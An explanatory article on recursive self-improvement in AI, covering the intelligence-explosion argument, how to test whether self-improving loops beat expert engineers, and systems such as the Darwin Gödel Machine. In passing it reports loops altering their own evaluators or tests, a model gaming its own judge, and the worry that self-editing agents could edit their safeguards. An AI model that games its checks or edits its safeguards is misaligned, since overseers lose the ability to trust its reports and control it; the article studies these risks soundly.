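# Recursive self-improvement in AI: the promise, the evidence, and whether automated loops exceed expert engineering

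## What is recursive self-improvement, and what does it promise?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which a system improves its own capabilities, and the improved system carries out the next round. In artificial intelligence, the system may be a single program that edits its own code, or a whole research operation of people, AI agents and automated tests that uses its results to get further ones. The idea dates from the 1960s but remained mostly theoretical until the 2020s, when researchers began to build limited versions around large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude.

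### Good's argument

The argument for an "intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Those machines would be better designers in turn, and the process would leave human intelligence far behind.

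Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some later writers drop this condition, which the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quotes in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

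The weak point in Good's argument is the assumption that the improvement repeats. His definition yields a machine that can design a better one, but it doesn't specify how much better or how long the work takes. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, restates the argument as a chain of generations in which each machine creates a more intelligent one. This chain needs what Chalmers calls the "proportionality thesis" (quoted in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2013 *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*), which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Without that premise, the explosion might never happen. If each gain were half the size of the one before, the machines would keep improving forever, but their total gain would never exceed twice the first.

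The definition is also stricter than the argument requires, because a machine that surpassed people at designing AI systems but was mediocre at everything else could start the same chain.

### Yudkowsky's narrower idea

Yudkowsky, a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, popularised the term "recursive self-improvement". *Recursive Self-Improvement*, one of a series of posts he wrote in 2008 during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, defines it narrowly as an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms, the procedures it uses to remember, search and reason.

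His example compares two ordinary-looking programming jobs. In the first, someone asks an AI to write a chess program. The AI writes it and is unchanged afterwards. In the second, someone asks for a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. The AI's own memory runs on X, so it can install the new algorithm in itself and start the next job with a better memory.

On this view, human progress has never had that form. People invented farming, writing and science, and each invention made the next ones easier, but the human brain stayed the same. Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* describes the brain as a protected level beneath these inventions, much as natural selection was beneath the evolution of species. An AI that could redesign itself completely would have no protected level. Hanson doubted that the difference was so sharp. He replied that new channels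 of growth have opened further channels before, and that whether one calls the AI case new depends on which features one compares.

Self-modification alone does not produce runaway growth, and Yudkowsky gave two examples where it stalled. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can speed itself up once by processing its own code, but running it again gains nothing. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, made a few useful revisions, including some to the rules for making revisions, and then stopped making progress. Yudkowsky compared such cases to a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys one bond that pays $500 a year. His income rises to $100,500 and stays there, and it compounds only if he keeps reinvesting the interest.

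To tell a strong loop from a weak one, Yudkowsky proposed changing the capability and seeing how much the rate of progress changes. He imagined Intel's engineers in 2008 receiving computers from 2018, sealed so that the engineers could not learn from the designs. He guessed that chips would then double in power about every seventeen months instead of every eighteen. If that guess is right, computers help to design better computers, but the feedback is weak. The same test applies to any company whose engineers use its own AI, where the question is how much their progress would change if the AI were much better or much worse. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had no clear line between a "tremendous" effect and a merely "fractional" one, and the posts do not provide one.

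Researchers now often use the term more broadly than Yudkowsky did. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats RSI as a process that can involve AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together, with no single program rewriting itself. On this account, the improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for further improvement. AI doing a growing share of the work does not establish that this is happening.

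### From proof to trial and test

In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) proposed the strictest test for whether a program should change its own code. His Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. Its designers also give it axioms, which are formal statements describing its hardware, its initial code, what they know about its environment, and a utility function that assigns a number to how well things go. The proof searcher looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now gives higher expected utility than keeping the current code. When the searcher finds both, the machine runs the replacement, which may overwrite anything, including the searcher.

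Schmidhuber showed that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, relative to its axioms and its utility function. The machine changes its code only after proving that switching is better than keeping the current code. Keeping the current code includes the option of searching for a better rewrite, so the proof also shows that waiting for one is not worthwhile.

The drawback is that a Gödel machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that in any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, some true statements have no proof, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would miss some improvements. A real machine would also miss every improvement whose proof takes more time or memory than it has. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine.

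The difficulty is worse for systems based on language models. A useful change might be a reworded instruction or a different mix of training data, and nobody has axioms from which to derive how a network with billions of adjustable numbers will respond to it, or which tasks users will bring. It is easier to run the old and new versions on the same tasks and compare their scores, so engineers let the system propose a change, test it, and keep it if the score rises. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 coding agent that rewrites its own code, is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but relies on tests instead of proofs. Testing gives up the guarantee that a proof provides for everything its axioms cover. A test score applies only to the tasks in the test, and a change can raise it by luck or by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

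### The parts of the system, and who checks the changes

A modern AI agent has two main parts. The base model is the trained neural network, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) determine its behaviour. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is everything around the model that makes it a working agent: prompts, tools, memory, search procedures and control code. A harness is mostly ordinary text and code, so an agent can read and edit it far more easily than it can alter billions of weights.

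An evaluator determines which version of a system is better. It may be a test suite, a measured error rate or a second model acting as judge. Many self-improvement systems have two loops. In the inner loop, an agent works on tasks. The outer loop rewrites that agent and keeps the versions that the evaluator scores higher. People can write the outer loop once and leave it fixed, or let the system change it too.

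Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorted the field along two axes, one of which is what the system improves.

| What the system improves | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use, including its outputs and harness | An agent stores a new skill after a failed task | 393 |
| Its base model, through training | A model trains on data that it generated | 340 |
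| Its evaluator | Researchers or the system itself build a stricter judge | 318 |
| The research process | An agent proposes and runs machine-learning experiments | 139 |

The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The other axis is how involved people remain. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal selects the changes while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all the papers describe work with a human on the loop. The counts are a rough guide because a single annotator hand-corrected a rule-based sorting and companies do not publish all their work.

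Chen and colleagues think every other part of a self-improving system depends on the evaluator. They rank evaluators from formal proof checkers, the strongest, to a model's unaided assessment of its own work, the weakest, and find that self-improvement has gone furthest where the evaluator is strong, as in code and mathematics. They also distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a fixed outside evaluator judges every change, from open-ended RSI, in which the system also modifies the criteria or mechanisms of improvement. Most published work is bounded self-refinement.

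### Better output, better system, better improver

People use "self-improvement" for three different achievements, and evidence for one often passes as evidence for another. A formula from Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, makes the difference plain:

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Here X is the thing that changes, k is the round number, Φ is the feedback, and I is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. The three claims differ in what X is.

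A system can improve its output without improving itself. For example, a language model can draft an answer, criticise the draft and rewrite it, which may make the answer better but leaves the model unchanged. However, Chen and colleagues report that language models without outside feedback largely fail to correct their own reasoning, and sometimes make it worse.

A system improves itself when it improves its own base model or harness. For example, a coding agent that keeps losing track of large projects might write a small search tool and add it to its harness. A different and perhaps better agent then handles every later task.

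A system improves its ability to improve itself when X is the improver, and the formula becomes Iₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Iₖ; Φₖ). The coding agent might rewrite how it diagnoses its failures, then find more useful changes in the same number of attempts. A rising task score cannot show that the improver has improved. Liu and colleagues point out that an improver that never changes can produce a long series of better agents.

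*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts an older scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that makes the same distinction. Weak RSI, such as automatic search for better network designs, optimizes performance within a fixed framework and meets diminishing returns. Strong RSI improves the capacity to improve. The paper adds that no deployed system had convincingly reached strong RSI as of July 2026.

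An undated web essay, also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds the condition that a system must make its own evaluator stricter without gaining the power to cheat it. A system could become much better at finding changes without meeting this condition, if the same fixed test suite kept judging them.

### Why the prospect attracts and alarms

An AI system that improves its own ability to make improvements could turn a single advance into a series, with each round requiring fewer resources or bringing a larger gain than the last. Good wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Expectations in late 2026 are nearly as high. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who predicted in November that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months, and that this would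 lead to AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. Salvaggio doubts that progress on automatically checkable tasks such as coding will carry over to choosing what to work on. He compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker.

The alarm comes from the same mechanism. A system that can edit the code it runs on may also be able to edit the safeguards in that code, so some of the researchers whom Chen and colleagues survey want controls kept outside the agent's reach. Errors can compound along with abilities. If a model judges its own training data, its biases shape its successor, which then judges the next batch. Researchers have already observed this at small scale. A fast loop would also leave people little time to notice problems. Yudkowsky expected such a loop either to fizzle or to run away, but he held that even a runaway need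 not be a disaster and that the outcome would depend on the system's goals. Outsiders would struggle even to establish that a runaway was under way. To agree on a slowdown, governments would need a way to show that a training process is not improving itself beyond some limit, and Chen and colleagues found almost no technical work on this.

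## What would show that an automated loop has surpassed expert engineers?

An agent that doubles its own score may still be worse than one a good engineer would build, so a claim that a loop has surpassed experts needs a comparison with experts. It also has to specify what the loop does better. The table lists five such claims, ordered by how much evidence each needs.

| Claim | Experiment that would establish it |
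|---|---|
| The agent is better than its starting point | Run the first and final versions again, on equal budgets, after the loop has finished choosing |
| It is level with expert practice | Add the best agent that experts have built, and repeat the runs until they rule out any gap that would matter |
| It beats experts on the tuned task | Run the same comparison, and find a lead too large for chance to explain |
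| It beats experts on held-out tasks | Freeze both agents and compare them on tasks that the loop never used to choose changes |
| The loop has become a better improver | Give the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and budget, and compare what they produce |

A loop can achieve the last of these without the others, by getting better at making improvements while its agents remain worse than the experts' agents. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) sets a higher standard for the first claim by requiring held-out tasks there too. That is reasonable when a paper announces a better coding agent, because "better" then means more than a higher score on one benchmark.

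Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tested most of these claims on AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an AI research agent. They work at Weco AI, whose engineers had spent two years developing such an agent by hand. On the tasks that the loop used to choose its changes, the agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while the hand-built agent scored 0.749. This comparison is biased towards the loop, because 0.778 was the best of up to 100 noisy scores. The final agent also matched or beat the hand-built one on each of four benchmarks that the loop had not used to choose its changes.

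Other loops have done worse on held-out tasks. *RecurSciBench* (2026) measures whether self-improving agents get better at data-driven scientific research. Across 24 evolved versions of four agent systems, the overall change on 20 test tasks ranged from a loss of 3.34% to a gain of 2.62%, and half of the versions got worse.

### Testing the improver

An improver is hard to judge from its loop's scores because the system it works on changes from round to round. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver would raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8, because B is easier to improve. If a loop's early improver works on A and its later improver works on B, the later one looks better by 0.7, although the two are equally good.

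A swap test removes this confusion. The experimenter gives both improvers identical copies of one system and the same budget, then tests the resulting systems on held-out tasks. In one test on MetaRSI, a 2026 system, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9.

These tests are rare. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as RSI. Of these, 26 claim a better improver, but only 4 ran a swap test with matched budgets. One of the four tested a code-improving program called STOP and found that the revised improver helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on the weaker models GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. Another 7 studies compared a loop whose improver could change with one whose improver stayed fixed. That comparison shows whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run, but it cannot isolate the improver's contribution because the two loops soon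 work on different systems.

Srikanth and colleagues compared an agent from the AIDE² run with the experts' own hand-built agent, in what they call the ignition test. Each agent drove the outer loop in three runs, all from the same starting point. The average final score was 0.780 for the AIDE² agent and 0.782 for the hand-built one. They called the result inconclusive because the runs varied a good deal and more of them would have cost too much.

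A swap test can also mislead if it reports only the difference between two improvers, because an improver that damages a system less than its predecessor did would come out ahead. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) therefore also requires the revised improver's own gain to be positive. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes a further step, in which the updated improver revises itself twice, once with what it has learned since the update and once without. The revision made with the new knowledge must beat both the other revision and its parent. Showing that gains compound would also require a series of swap tests in which the later improver's advantage keeps growing, with the total cost stated.

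### Conditions for a fair comparison

An automated loop can appear to surpass expert engineers because the expert baseline is weak. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019) describes how weak baselines misled research on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. For years, researchers using the standard ML10M dataset compared new methods with poorly tuned old ones, because journals and conferences reward new methods more than careful tuning of known ones. The Netflix Prize, a public contest, produced much better baselines because contestants could improve their rank by tuning old methods.

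Public contests are a good source of expert baselines if researchers use the current record. Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the least time. They started their agents from the leading code of August 2025, after human contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3.

When people perform the task as part of the experiment, the human baseline will be artificially low if they lack time, tools or a reason to try hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, requires evaluators to report at least how long participants had and what resources they could use.

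The automated loop and the engineers also need equal budgets. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recommends counting all costs, including the cost of running experiments. In the AIDE² tests, each agent had a fixed dollar budget for each selection task, which covered both using the language model and running its code.

Whether AI agents or human experts do better can depend on the budget. METR's analysis suggests that on most tasks, agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. It defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the largest budget at which the agent still matches or beats a person with the same budget. On some tasks, agents now stay ahead even at the largest budgets researchers have tried. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at experimental research, included in its costs experts' time at $119 an hour, graphics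 processors at $2.50 an hour, and model usage fees. On four of its tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 consistently outperformed the experts at lower cost.

An agent's results also depend on how it divides its processor time. *Infrathon* (2026) compares one long run with the best of several short runs with the same total time, on six tasks in optimizing AI software. The long run won 9 of 12 comparisons, but Claude Opus 5.5 did better with short runs on three of the six tasks. So when a loop beats a single attempt by its starting agent, the gain may come only from making more attempts.

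*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate system that evolves programs with language models, with two much simpler methods at the same budget of $20 per problem. One method asked a model for many independent programs and kept the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems. The other included some earlier programs in each new request, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine. Only 37% of the RSI studies that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examine include a comparison at a matched budget.

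Giving two agents equal budgets to run doesn't account for the time and resources spent developing them. The main AIDE² run took eight days, while the hand-built agent took two years, which makes the loop's result more impressive. But this compares the loop with the engineers' product, and the engineers had aims besides scoring well on these benchmarks, such as fitting the agent into a commercial service. A direct contest would give the engineers and the loop the same starting code, development budget and private test.

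Neither side's result is reliable without repeated runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran each configuration ten times, and the gap between its highest and lowest scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. They calculated that detecting a two-point gain takes about 9 runs and a one-point gain about 36 (cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, 2026). Researchers also need to repeat the loop itself, because a single run may have been lucky. Only 22% of the RSI studies tested the results of two or more complete runs.

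The loop must also be unable to alter its evaluator. Jin and colleagues' speedrun environment lets agents edit any of the training code, but substitutes its own training data, validation settings and loss function (the formula that measures error) when the code runs. This prevents an agent from winning by redefining error, but also from finding a better loss function.

An evaluator that the loop cannot alter can still be wrong. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite an experiment in which a model trained against its own judgement. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors, so an outside judge does not necessarily solve the problem. In another case, a system for writing proofs appeared to beat a human-engineered one until researchers removed its own grader from the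 panel. It then scored 4.03, against 4.08 for the human-engineered system. Ordinary software tests can also miss much of what experts care about. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent AI-written changes that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests.

The last condition is that evaluators count the human help a loop receives. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times on a problem about packing circles into a square, with expert hints in the prompt, and it found the best known result from an earlier study every time. With minimal hints, it did so in one of three runs. On another problem, where the goal was to reduce a bound, every method reduced it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem, every method reached 0.3482, so the human reformulation brought a far larger gain than the automated search had. The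 count should also include help during a run. In a robotics experiment that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe, people repaired the harness about twice for every change the loop accepted.

### How chance can look like improvement

Suppose an agent solves 50% of a set of tasks on average, and a loop tries 100 edits, none of which makes any difference. Each edited version scores 50 plus a random error with a standard deviation of one point. About 16 versions will score above 51, and two or three above 52. The best will score about 52.5, because the largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The loop will keep that version and report a gain of about 2.5 points, even though the edit had no effect.

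The expected false gain grows with the number of attempts, from about 1.5 points for 10 useless edits to 3.2 for 1,000. It can also look like steady progress. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that a loop that makes 99 useless proposals, and accepts each one that sets a new best score, will accept about four of them. The three complete AIDE² runs accepted seven, two and four changes, an average of 4.3. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so it does not fit real loops exactly. Still, the number of accepted changes is little evidence that AIDE² improved, and the main evidence that it did comes from the four outside benchmarks.

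A second test set corrects the error. The experimenter splits the tasks into two sets at the start and lets the loop use only the first. When the loop has chosen a winner, the experimenter freezes it and runs both the winner and the original agent on the second set. The winner's 2.5 points of luck came from its runs on the first set and do not carry over, so both versions score 50 on average if the two sets are equally hard. An edit that really added two points would still show a two-point gain on average.

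Fresh runs on the first set would also remove the luck, but unlike the second set, they could not expose an edit that works only because it suits the first set's tasks.

One run of each version on the second set is not enough. If each score again has a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a useless edit could easily appear to raise or lower the score by a point. Averaging nine runs of each version reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.5 points.

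Gideoni and colleagues observed selection error when they had three automated methods design harnesses for math competition questions. The methods chose harnesses by their scores on the 2024 questions, and accuracy fell by more than 10 points on the 2025 questions. The newer questions were probably harder, but a simple hand-written harness, which asks the model several times and takes the most common answer, lost only about 5 points and beat all three. The automated harnesses also scored lower when the researchers ran them again on the 2024 questions.

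The second set works only if researchers don't use it to select changes. If they see a disappointing result, return to the loop and test its next winner on the same set, they are selecting by luck again. Since new tasks are expensive, *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes a method called REUSE for loops that must keep using one benchmark. It accepts a change only if the evidence remains strong after accounting for all earlier comparisons, and it limits the chance of accepting even one false improvement to a level that the user sets. In the paper's experiments, up to 20.7% of the changes that other methods accepted were not improvements. REUSE accepted no false improvements, and its final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative.

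### Criteria for recursive self-design

Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, address a narrower question, which is when an AI system counts as redesigning itself. They set four conditions:

- The target system has parts, such as code, prompts, tools or memory, that are open to inspection and change.
- An AI-driven process proposes the changes, so random mutation or patches written by people do not qualify.
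- Results on an external task influence which versions survive.
- Surviving versions can serve as starting points for later rounds.

The system need not change the weights of its base model, but Li and colleagues distinguish redesign from ordinary tuning. Changing the number of retries would be weak evidence of redesign, while adding a new tool for editing files would be stronger evidence because it changes how the agent works. They judge that the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-rewriting coding agent of 2025, fully meets all four conditions, and that three other systems meet some of them only in part. They base these qualitative judgements on published descriptions and report no new experimental results.

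None of the conditions requires the system to improve. The loop that tried 100 useless edits could meet all four if an AI proposed the edits and later rounds built on the winner. Meeting the conditions can show that a process is recursive, but the experiments described above are needed to show whether it has surpassed experts.

Li and colleagues also divide the work between people, who go from "0 to 1", and AI, which goes from "1 to N". For the Darwin Gödel Machine, people supplied the first agent, its tools, the benchmarks, the rule for choosing which agents to modify and the safety restrictions. The agents then read their own test logs, proposed changes and edited their code to produce successors, but they could not change the outer loop that organised the search.

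This division accurately describes that experiment, and the circle-packing results show why the human share should be recorded. It is less sound as a general account of what people and AI systems can do. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes a benchmark, HarnessDev, that tests AI systems on both building a harness and improving one. Experiments can therefore test whether AI can do the "0-to-1" part, and the answer may change as models improve.

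The boundary is also unclear in existing loops. Li and colleagues classify a new editing tool invented by an agent in the loop as "1-to-N" work, but the first agent's editing tool as "0-to-1" work because people supplied it. They assign evaluation to people, but an agent in the AIDE² run repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever any test case failed. In 14 of the 90 studies that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined, the system changed its own evaluator, scoring guide or tests.

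Engineers borrow from published designs, and base models learn from human code, so finding out whether an idea was new requires separate tests of where it came from. It is more informative to list who supplied each part of an experiment and then remove parts to measure their importance, as Gideoni and colleagues did with the expert hints.

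## How does an agent rewrite its own harness, and what does it find?

A coding agent can edit its own harness as it would any other software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used this to turn one simple agent into a family tree of modified copies. The systems that followed in 2026 keep the same basic loop but change some steps.

### The loop, step by step

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) works roughly like this:

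```
archive = [first agent]
repeat 80 times:
    parent = pick an agent from the archive
    plan   = study one of the parent's failures, propose one change
    child  = parent edits a copy of its own code to follow the plan
    if child can still edit code:
        score child on the benchmark
        add child to archive
return the agent with the highest score
```

An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. Each agent gets a weight

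w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is its number of working children. Its chance is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.10, while one that solves 40% and has none has a weight of 0.27. The loop is therefore more likely to pick the weaker agent, because it has explored less of what that agent could become.

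OpenAI's model o1 then diagnoses the parent. It reads the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, the parent's submitted solution, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. It proposes one improvement in the form of a GitHub issue, the kind of request programmers file on a software project. The parent then makes the change in a copy of its own code. Since o1 sees the private tests, it could in principle pass on the answers. Zhang and colleagues told it to propose only general improvements, and they found no hard-coded solutions when they inspected the logs and edits.

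Testing happens in stages to save money. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real software problems, each child first tries 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. Children that pass try another 50. A child that solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive goes on to 140 more.

The DGM discards a child only if it is broken, so the archive also keeps children that score worse than their parents. Two such children, from iterations 4 and 56, were ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, and their later descendants outscored every earlier agent.

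### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

The first agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one to run shell commands and one to view or overwrite whole files. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept it simple so that improvement would be easy to see. After 80 iterations, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

A second experiment used Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, and tested the agents with OpenAI's o3-mini. On the full benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7% of tasks and the first agent 14.2%. On the 50 tasks the loop used to compare agents, the score rose more, from 14.0% to 38.0%. Some of that gain probably came from selecting agents by their scores on those same tasks.

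Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the loop with one feature removed or changed:

| Version of the loop | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the highest-scoring agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so each edit builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive did worst, but it is a weak baseline because it builds on the latest agent even when that agent is worse than its parent. Always building on the best agent is a more sensible alternative, and the complete DGM scored about 10 points higher than that on SWE-bench.

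The version in which the first agent makes every edit is the most relevant to recursion. Its improver never changes, yet it gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the complete DGM. Most of the progress therefore did not need a better improver. The remaining 11 points may have come from a better improver, plausibly because a better editing tool helps an agent modify itself as well as fix other people's software. The first agent must rewrite a whole file to change a single line. In the complete DGM, 51.3% of child agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every edit.

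Evidence that the agent becomes a better improver is still limited. Each version had one reported run on SWE-bench, and the complete DGM cost more than twice as much as the version with a fixed improver, which cost about $10,000. The two loops also worked on different parents, a problem that only a swap test would remove. Sakana AI, where several of the researchers worked, makes a stronger claim in its announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, stating that a higher coding score "means it has also gotten better at improving itself". Zhang and colleagues describe this link as a key assumption of their work.

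On SWE-bench, the DGM's best agent nearly matched a leading open-source agent built by expert engineers but scored well below the best closed commercial agents. It solved 50.0% of 200 tasks, while OpenHands with CodeAct v2.1 solved 51.0% of the same tasks with the same base model. OpenHands was the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced by April 2025. The best closed commercial agents were then scoring about 70% on SWE-bench, but some of them ran on newer base models, so harness design does not explain the whole gap. On Polyglot, the DGM's agent clearly beat Aider, a popular coding agent from the developer of that benchmark.

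### What it changed

The published code shows six edits between the first agent and the best one on SWE-bench, in this order:

1. Reject a solution that is empty or changes only test files, and make up to three attempts.
2. View a chosen range of lines instead of a whole file.
3. Replace one exact passage instead of overwriting a whole file.
4. Summarise older messages when the conversation outgrows the amount of text that the model can read at once.
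5. Produce several candidate solutions, test each one, and pick the best.
6. Show the model its earlier attempts and their test results before it tries again.

Agent builders already knew these techniques. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, name editing interfaces, context compaction (shortening the history that the model reads) and retry loops as standard products of manual engineering. Zhang and colleagues cite 2023 work on agents that reflect on their failures. Trying several times and keeping the best attempt is a common way to improve any model's results.

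The first agent's code already contained some of the pieces. It had functions for running regression tests, which check that existing features still work, and for asking a model to choose between tied solutions. The DGM's contribution was to connect the pieces into a procedure that raised the score.

The extra attempts also make the final agent more expensive to run. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger agents tended to cost more, but they did not compare the first and final agents at equal cost. A simple instruction to try three times might have produced part of the gain.

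### What the 2026 systems changed

Several successors changed how the loop searches. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by all its descendants rather than by its own score alone, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while it works on a task.

Meta-Harness changed what the improver can read by saving the code, scores and full execution records of all earlier candidates as files. The improver can search any of these files and choose which candidate to build on. It is a separate coding agent, so the agent being improved does not need to be a good programmer. Shah and Kathrotia report that the search stalled near its starting level when the improver saw only scores or short summaries. With the full records, it could find problems that recurred across dozens of runs. A single failed run is a poor guide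 because it mixes accidents, such as a mistyped command, with real faults in the harness.

Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE) has a similar focus. *HarnessX* (2026) groups it with systems that rewrite a harness's source code and try to show both how the agent behaves and why each edit was made.

*Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (RHI; Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduced the computation the loop needs. It treats the harness as a text that assigns roles to several agents and specifies their instructions, what information they exchange and when each one acts. In each round, the agents carry out the task once. A language model compares the output with the previous round's output, and another model call revises the text using all the comparisons so far. Comparing every pair among ten candidate harnesses would take ten runs and 45 comparisons, while a round of RHI takes one run and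 one comparison.

Lee and colleagues tested RHI on 30 synthetic machine-learning research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. After a few rounds, Claude models on a high reasoning setting beat the same models on their most expensive settings. For Claude Opus 4.8, RHI also cut the cost by up to 60%. The models did not write longer outputs, and Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to a better flow of information between the agents. However, all the judges were language models, and they compared each harness on a task after several revisions for that same task, so the result is weaker evidence than a rise in the number of tests passed.

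HarnessX aims to prevent edits from breaking what already works. It builds a harness from small parts that attach at eight fixed points in an agent's run, such as just before a call to the model or just after a tool returns a result, so an improver can swap one part without touching the others. In each round, Claude Opus 4.6 summarises the execution records, plans changes, writes candidate harnesses and criticises them. A fixed program then rejects any candidate that fails a task the harness had already solved.

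Across five benchmarks and three base models, HarnessX improved scores in 14 of the 15 combinations, and the average gain was 14.5 percentage points. The largest gain was on ALFWorld, a benchmark of planning tasks, where the small model Qwen3.5-9B went from 53.0% to 97.0%. These figures are probably too high because they use each run's best score, measured on the same tasks that the loop used to develop its edits. On a sample of 55 SWE-bench tasks, for example, GPT-5.4 rose from 45.5% to 63.6% by round 3 but fell back to 50.9% by round 5.

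A loop can do gradual damage despite its checks. In one test of customer-service dialogues for a telecom company, the loop kept adding reminders to the harness. Compliance with the rules rose from 89.5% to 100%, then fell to 80.7% as the reminders began to conflict. The check missed the early decline because it counted a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. Under that rule, if an agent's chance of success on each attempt drops from 90% to 60%, it still passes 84% of the time.

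The researchers fixed this by keeping several versions of the harness and sending each task to the version with the best record on similar tasks. GPT-5.4 then finished at 87.4% on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step research questions. With a single harness, it had peaked at 73.8% and ended at 49.5%. The four-step improver mattered less than this routing. When the researchers replaced it with a single Claude Code session per round, the final score was 86.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

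### Changing the harness and the weights

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) adds model training to harness editing. At each step, a supervising model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chooses either to edit the harness or to train the base model, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. In the three experiments, the supervisor edited the harness until progress stalled and then switched to training.

| Task | At the start | Harness edits only | With training as well | Previous best |
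|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying charges in Chinese criminal cases (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Speeding up a graphics-processor program (microseconds, lower is better) | about 14,000 | 12,483 | 1,017 | 1,161 |
| Removing noise from gene-activity data (score, higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

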